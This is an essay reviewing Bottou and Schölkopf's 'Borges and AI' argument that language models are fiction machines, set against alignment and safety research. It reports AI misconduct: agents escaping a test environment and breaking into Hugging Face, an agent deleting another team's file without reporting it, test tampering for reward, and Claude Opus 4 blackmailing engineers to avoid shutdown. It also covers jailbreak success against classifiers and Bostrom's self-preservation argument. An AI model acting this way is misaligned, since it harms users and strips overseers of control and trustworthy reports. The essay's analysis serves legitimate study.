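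A 2026 experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, is closer still to Bottou and Schölkopf's argument. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst recounts that the researchers added invented accounts of AI systems making good or bad decisions to the training data, and the models later behaved accordingly. More accounts of good behaviour reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect weakened but survived fine-tuning. This is good evidence that models take their roles from stories. It also makes the Purifiers' task look less hopeless than Bottou and Schölkopf suggest by calling the attempts vain, since people who can't remove every bad story may still be able to add a larger number of good ones.

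### The curse of alignment

Bottou mentions "the curse of alignment" in his announcement of the SIAM News article but does not define it there. The closest explanation in his summary is his complaint that people focus on hallucinations and ignore the value of making things up. If that is what he means, the curse is that training a model to be dependable also makes it less inventive.

Vasant Dhar hosted Bottou on his podcast in March 2026 and wrote about the theme that month in *AI as a Fiction Machine* (Psychology Today, 2026). In Dhar's account, Bottou argues that fiction machines can converse remarkably well about situations far removed from their training data. Dhar attributes this to the models having learned general structures of language that carry over to new contexts, though he thinks theories that require new concepts remain harder for them. If confabulation and the ability to handle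 new situations both depend on those structures, suppressing confabulation could damage that ability.

There is some evidence of such a loss. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were more predictable, for instance favouring 7 when asked for a random number, and did worse at original writing and at games that reward unpredictable play.

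For many tasks that is a good trade. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, looked at tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source. Their fine-tuned models made up information in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Fine-tuning can also reduce vindications. For GPT-5, released four months after the flattering update, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. The share of sycophantic replies in its tests fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Whether alignment is a curse depends on what the developer rewards and what the user needs, and a novelist and an accountant may well want different models.

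### The Pythia

Bottou and Schölkopf expected that users would keep finding ways around fine-tuning, and that developers might therefore have to monitor models in use and steer them towards "safer" storylines. Developers now do this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes separate programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer. In a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, the share of attempts to extract dangerous information that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the chatbot needed about 24 percent more computing power. Four participants in a public challenge later passed all eight levels.

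The better such methods work, the more it matters who controls them. Bottou and Schölkopf argue that if almost everyone uses language models to think, whoever controls what the models write also has power over what people think, and they doubt that anyone can hold such power without misusing it. They compare the model to the Pythia, the priestess of Apollo at Delphi whose oracles Greek cities sought before going to war. A model, they write, has no regard for truth, but other people can manipulate it. Herodotus tells how King Cleomenes of Sparta had the Pythia herself corrupted so that she would declare his fellow king illegitimate. Bottou and Schölkopf worry most that people will want an oracle and willingly hand over their judgement.

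Experiments support the premise that developers can influence opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Fine-tuning for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions in the prompt made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

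One reply is that a model without alignment steers people too. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models without fine-tuning were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models fine-tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal and well-educated people. Neither set was neutral. Without fine-tuning, a model's slant depends on who wrote most of its training data. Where such models do echo their users, the users still get their vindications.

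The concern about concentrated power remains despite that reply, because a single company can change how its chatbot answers every user, while nobody chose the slant of the web or can change it overnight. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It reversed the update within days, partly because the flattery was so obvious that users complained. They would have found a slight bias on a tax proposal much harder to notice.

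## Whether the argument answers fears of AI, and how readers responded

The fear most people associate with AI is that a machine will turn against its makers. Bottou and Schölkopf treat that machine mainly as a product of science fiction. On their web page, they describe an "AI mythology" that perhaps begins with Homer. In the *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has golden maidens who can think and speak and help him walk. The modern examples are the film *2001*, Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the android Data from *Star Trek*, and *The Terminator*.

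Only some of these machines are monsters. The computer in *2001* kills most of its crew, and the machines in *The Terminator* try to exterminate humanity. But Homer's maidens serve their maker, Data is a loyal officer, and Asimov gave his robots laws against harming people. All of them are artificial people. This fits the paper's complaint, which is about enthusiasts as much as critics.

In the paper's abstract, Bottou and Schölkopf take two questions from this imagery: whether the machine will become sentient and rebel, and whether we will "experience a paperclip apocalypse". The second refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine far more capable than people has the single goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Before answering either question, they ask whether the imagery describes language models well. They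 compare using it to explaining the weather by the moods of the gods, a habit that took people centuries to lose.

"Borges and AI" argues that the usual imagery of AI is misleading, that language models have no intentions, and that the greater danger is people giving up their own judgement. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

### Paperclips without robots

A fear of AI can come from films and still have a good argument behind it, just as a storm still arrives when a farmer wrongly blames it on Zeus. "Borges and AI" cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example of this fear, but the book's main argument doesn't depend on any image from fiction.

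Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. He also argues that certain intermediate steps help with nearly every goal. A paperclip machine can't make more paperclips once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, and also a reason to acquire energy and materials. If the machine is much more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious, resent anyone or rebel, since the paperclip machine does exactly what someone told it to do. Bostrom warns against imagining such a machine as a kind of person.

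Bottou has not answered Bostrom in this detail, but one can reconstruct a good reply. Bostrom's argument starts from a machine that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it. If people assume that a language model is such a machine only because the robots in films are, then the premise does come from fiction. The perfect language model, which continues any text by drawing on all plausible ones, keeps no goal from one text to the next, so it would write the diary of a paperclip machine and then, just as readily, that of a monk.

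That reply answers anyone who applies Bostrom's argument to a pure text predictor. Whether it also applies to the systems people now use depends on whether those systems have anything like a goal.

### Tools and rewards

Bottou and Schölkopf say that intention plays no role in a perfect language model. Current systems differ from that ideal in two relevant ways.

Language models can act when they are connected to other programs, an arrangement called an agent. The model writes a line in an agreed format, such as a command to delete a file. A program outside the model runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The command is one more sentence in the story, but running it deletes a real file. Bottou and Schölkopf recognised this danger in 2023, when they warned against military systems that fire real missiles at imaginary threats.

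The other difference is training by reward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses it to explain a series of incidents that year. In July, for example, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

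Bengio hypothesises that such behaviour has two sources. Models first learn to imitate writing by people who were pursuing goals, so the patterns they imitate reflect those goals. Developers then train the models by trial and error to solve problems with checkable answers, complete tasks with tools, and please human raters. The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned a reward. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, which is the step about intermediate goals in Bostrom's argument. Bengio adds that human writing is full of examples of self-preservation, so imitation may strengthen the same tendency.

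Rewards can increase cheating that nobody meant to reward. In a made-up example, an agent solves a programming task honestly in 19 percent of attempts, fails in 76 percent, and alters the test so that it passes in the other 5 percent. The checker can't distinguish the two kinds of pass, so it gives both a reward of 1. Under the earlier formula for training with a reward and a penalty, with $\beta = 0.5$, honest passes rise to 55 percent of attempts and cheating to 15 percent.

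Bengio uses "seek" as one would of a plant that seeks sunlight, without claiming consciousness or human-like intent. Bottou and Schölkopf may well be right that language models have no intentions in the sense of conscious wishes, but Bengio's argument doesn't need them. Training by reward can produce intentions in a second sense, a stable tendency to find ways to a result, including ways that nobody suggested. Fears like Bostrom's depend only on this second sense.

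### What cheating rates can show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

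OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. All three are language models, so knowing that a program continues text helps very little in predicting how often it will cheat. Developers' choices presumably explain much of the difference, although we can't tell which choices from the rates alone.

The rates also don't measure intentions. The agent that deleted the file may have failed to check who was using it, which in a person would be carelessness. A low rate doesn't prove good character either, since a model may recognise the test and behave better during it. Researchers could change a task so that the shortcut no longer improved the score. If the agent then dropped the shortcut, that would suggest it was following the reward. If it still cheated, habit or imitation would be more likely.

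For safety, whether small misconduct predicts serious misconduct may matter more than what the models intend. Cawley (2026) makes that prediction in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some experimental support from an Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Researchers can test the prediction without settling the question of intent.

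### When the story reaches the training data

Bottou could still reply that misbehaving agents are acting out stories. He has not made this argument about agents, but Anthropic's account of one well-known case comes close to it.

In tests with invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to prevent its shutdown, in up to 96 percent of runs according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer technical version of that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning had consisted mostly of chats and had prepared the model poorly for acting through tools. They think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, took the prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it the way an AI in such a story would behave. One piece of evidence is that in a related test the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

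Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Misconduct fell, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma also reduced misconduct in these tests to zero or nearly zero.

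They name science fiction as the most likely source of the bad expectations, but this is an inference. They added good stories without removing the bad ones, and even if the good stories helped, that wouldn't show that the bad ones had caused the problem. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed "fictional stories", but the statement it quotes refers more broadly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Such text also includes news, research papers and warnings about AI.

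In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They filtered this text out, added accounts of AI behaving well, or added accounts of AI behaving badly. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. They also used a second set of questions for which nobody had written matching documents.

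| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI therefore led these models to make worse choices. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which did not extend to the other questions. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the added bad examples even did better than the one trained on unaltered data, possibly because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to discourage.

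The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction, because the filter, which removed about 9 percent of the training documents, took out general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile machines such as the computer in *2001*. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

Stories can change how a chatbot behaves even if they aren't about machines. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned chatbot did the same in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one. In further experiments, the chatbot picked up habits more often from helpful characters, who resemble a chatbot, than from dismissive ones. A novel about a helpful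 but resentful butler might therefore influence a chatbot more than one about a killer robot.

These results support the view of language models as fiction machines. Bottou and Schölkopf wrote in 2023 that a user who wonders about sentience gets answers drawn from science fiction, and an agent that blackmails an engineer may be drawing on the same source. The Next Web (2026) interpreted the blackmail as a learned pattern that matched the test, rather than the act of a machine with real goals.

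But the same results weaken the comparison with the weather, because stories about AI can change how an AI system behaves, while stories about Zeus had no effect on the weather. The imagery may therefore explain the first language models poorly and still become partly true of later ones. The engineer who receives the threat also has the same problem whether the system that sent it has goals or is continuing a thriller. Nor does imitation explain all of the behaviour, since reward, Bengio's second source, can favour tricks that are rare in human writing.

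### Which danger is greater

Bottou and Schölkopf contrast the fear of an all-knowing machine that may outlive us with a "darker" temptation to surrender our thoughts to it. In Borges's "The Library of Babel", humanity seems to be dying out, and the librarians have ruined themselves through quarrels, pilgrimages and despair, without any attack from the Library. Films like *The Terminator* don't show this kind of disaster, so a reader who knows only such films might miss it.

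The paper doesn't show that this disaster is more serious than a machine takeover, because it gives no estimate of how likely or how harmful either would be. In Bottou's defense, people already trust chatbots that flatter them, as the experiments on sycophancy found, while no machine has taken over the world. That is a good reason to work on the problem now, but it is little evidence of which outcome would be worse.

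The two dangers may also be harder to separate than the contrast suggests. Bengio traces both flattery and self-preservation to the same combination of imitation and reward. Someone who lets an agent manage their email and bank account without checking its work has given up some judgement, and so has given the agent more power to do harm.

### A small and mostly friendly response

The paper has had few published responses, most of them friendly, and does not seem to have drawn a detailed rebuttal. On their web page, Bottou and Schölkopf link to one comment, from the Substack newsletter Emsi's AI feed, and call it "insightful". The blog post *the tower of AI babel* (2023), published three weeks after the paper, summarises it with approval and adds an example of confabulation from neurology. When surgeons have cut the connection between the halves of a patient's brain, one half may produce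 an elaborate, invented reason for something the other half made the body do. The post ends by asking what the problem is if fiction enriches our lives.

The long essay *On Interpolatable Archives* extends the idea by describing a language model as an archive that blends its contents instead of retrieving them. It quotes Bottou and Schölkopf on the Library's unmarked books and cites a forerunner of the Library, Kurd Laßwitz's 1904 story "The Universal Library", which already raises concerns about forged documents and distorted history.

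The essay denies more firmly than the paper that AI systems are agents. It argues that a squirrel hesitating before a jump imagines the result and compares it with what it wants, and that AI does nothing of the kind. An amateur used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. According to the essay, the solution was already in the archive and the right prompt retrieved it. This explains too little, because the Library of Babel also contains every proof that fits in it, yet the librarians can't find them. The essay still needs to explain how a model can find one.

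Vasant Dhar also treats language models as fiction machines in his Psychology Today essay and considers whether they could write novels. He has reservations about their ability to produce theories that need new concepts, but he does not object to the comparison with fiction.

The literary scholars Rita Raley and Russell Samolsky (2024) also published an article called "Borges and AI", in the journal *Poetics Today*. It is about authorship and is not a response to Bottou. They explain the title as a play on Borges's short piece "Borges and I".

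Other researchers have separately reached similar conclusions. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that scientists who speak earnestly about thinking machines exploit their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans wrote in *Science* in 2025 that large models are a new cultural and social technology for using information that others have accumulated, rather than primarily intelligent agents.

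Shalizi makes the point more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth. He writes that the debate runs "on the level of myths", in which old tales about artificial minds have merged with even older hopes and fears about the end of the world. He compares chatbots to a library's card catalogue. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application is dealing, through the program, with the hundreds or thousands of people who wrote earlier ones.

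This view shares Bottou and Schölkopf's image of a library and their distrust of myth, but its library holds the work of real authors rather than imaginary texts. It therefore better explains whose work a model uses and why its answers are often right, while the fiction machine better explains why a model will describe a country that doesn't exist.

Shalizi's position has the same difficulty with intention. He writes that language models lack goals even in the sense in which a thermostat has one, and that they neither reason nor plan. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that they don't reason. A programming agent also has at least as much of a goal as a thermostat does. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature, while the agent runs a test, reads the error message and changes the code until the test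 passes.
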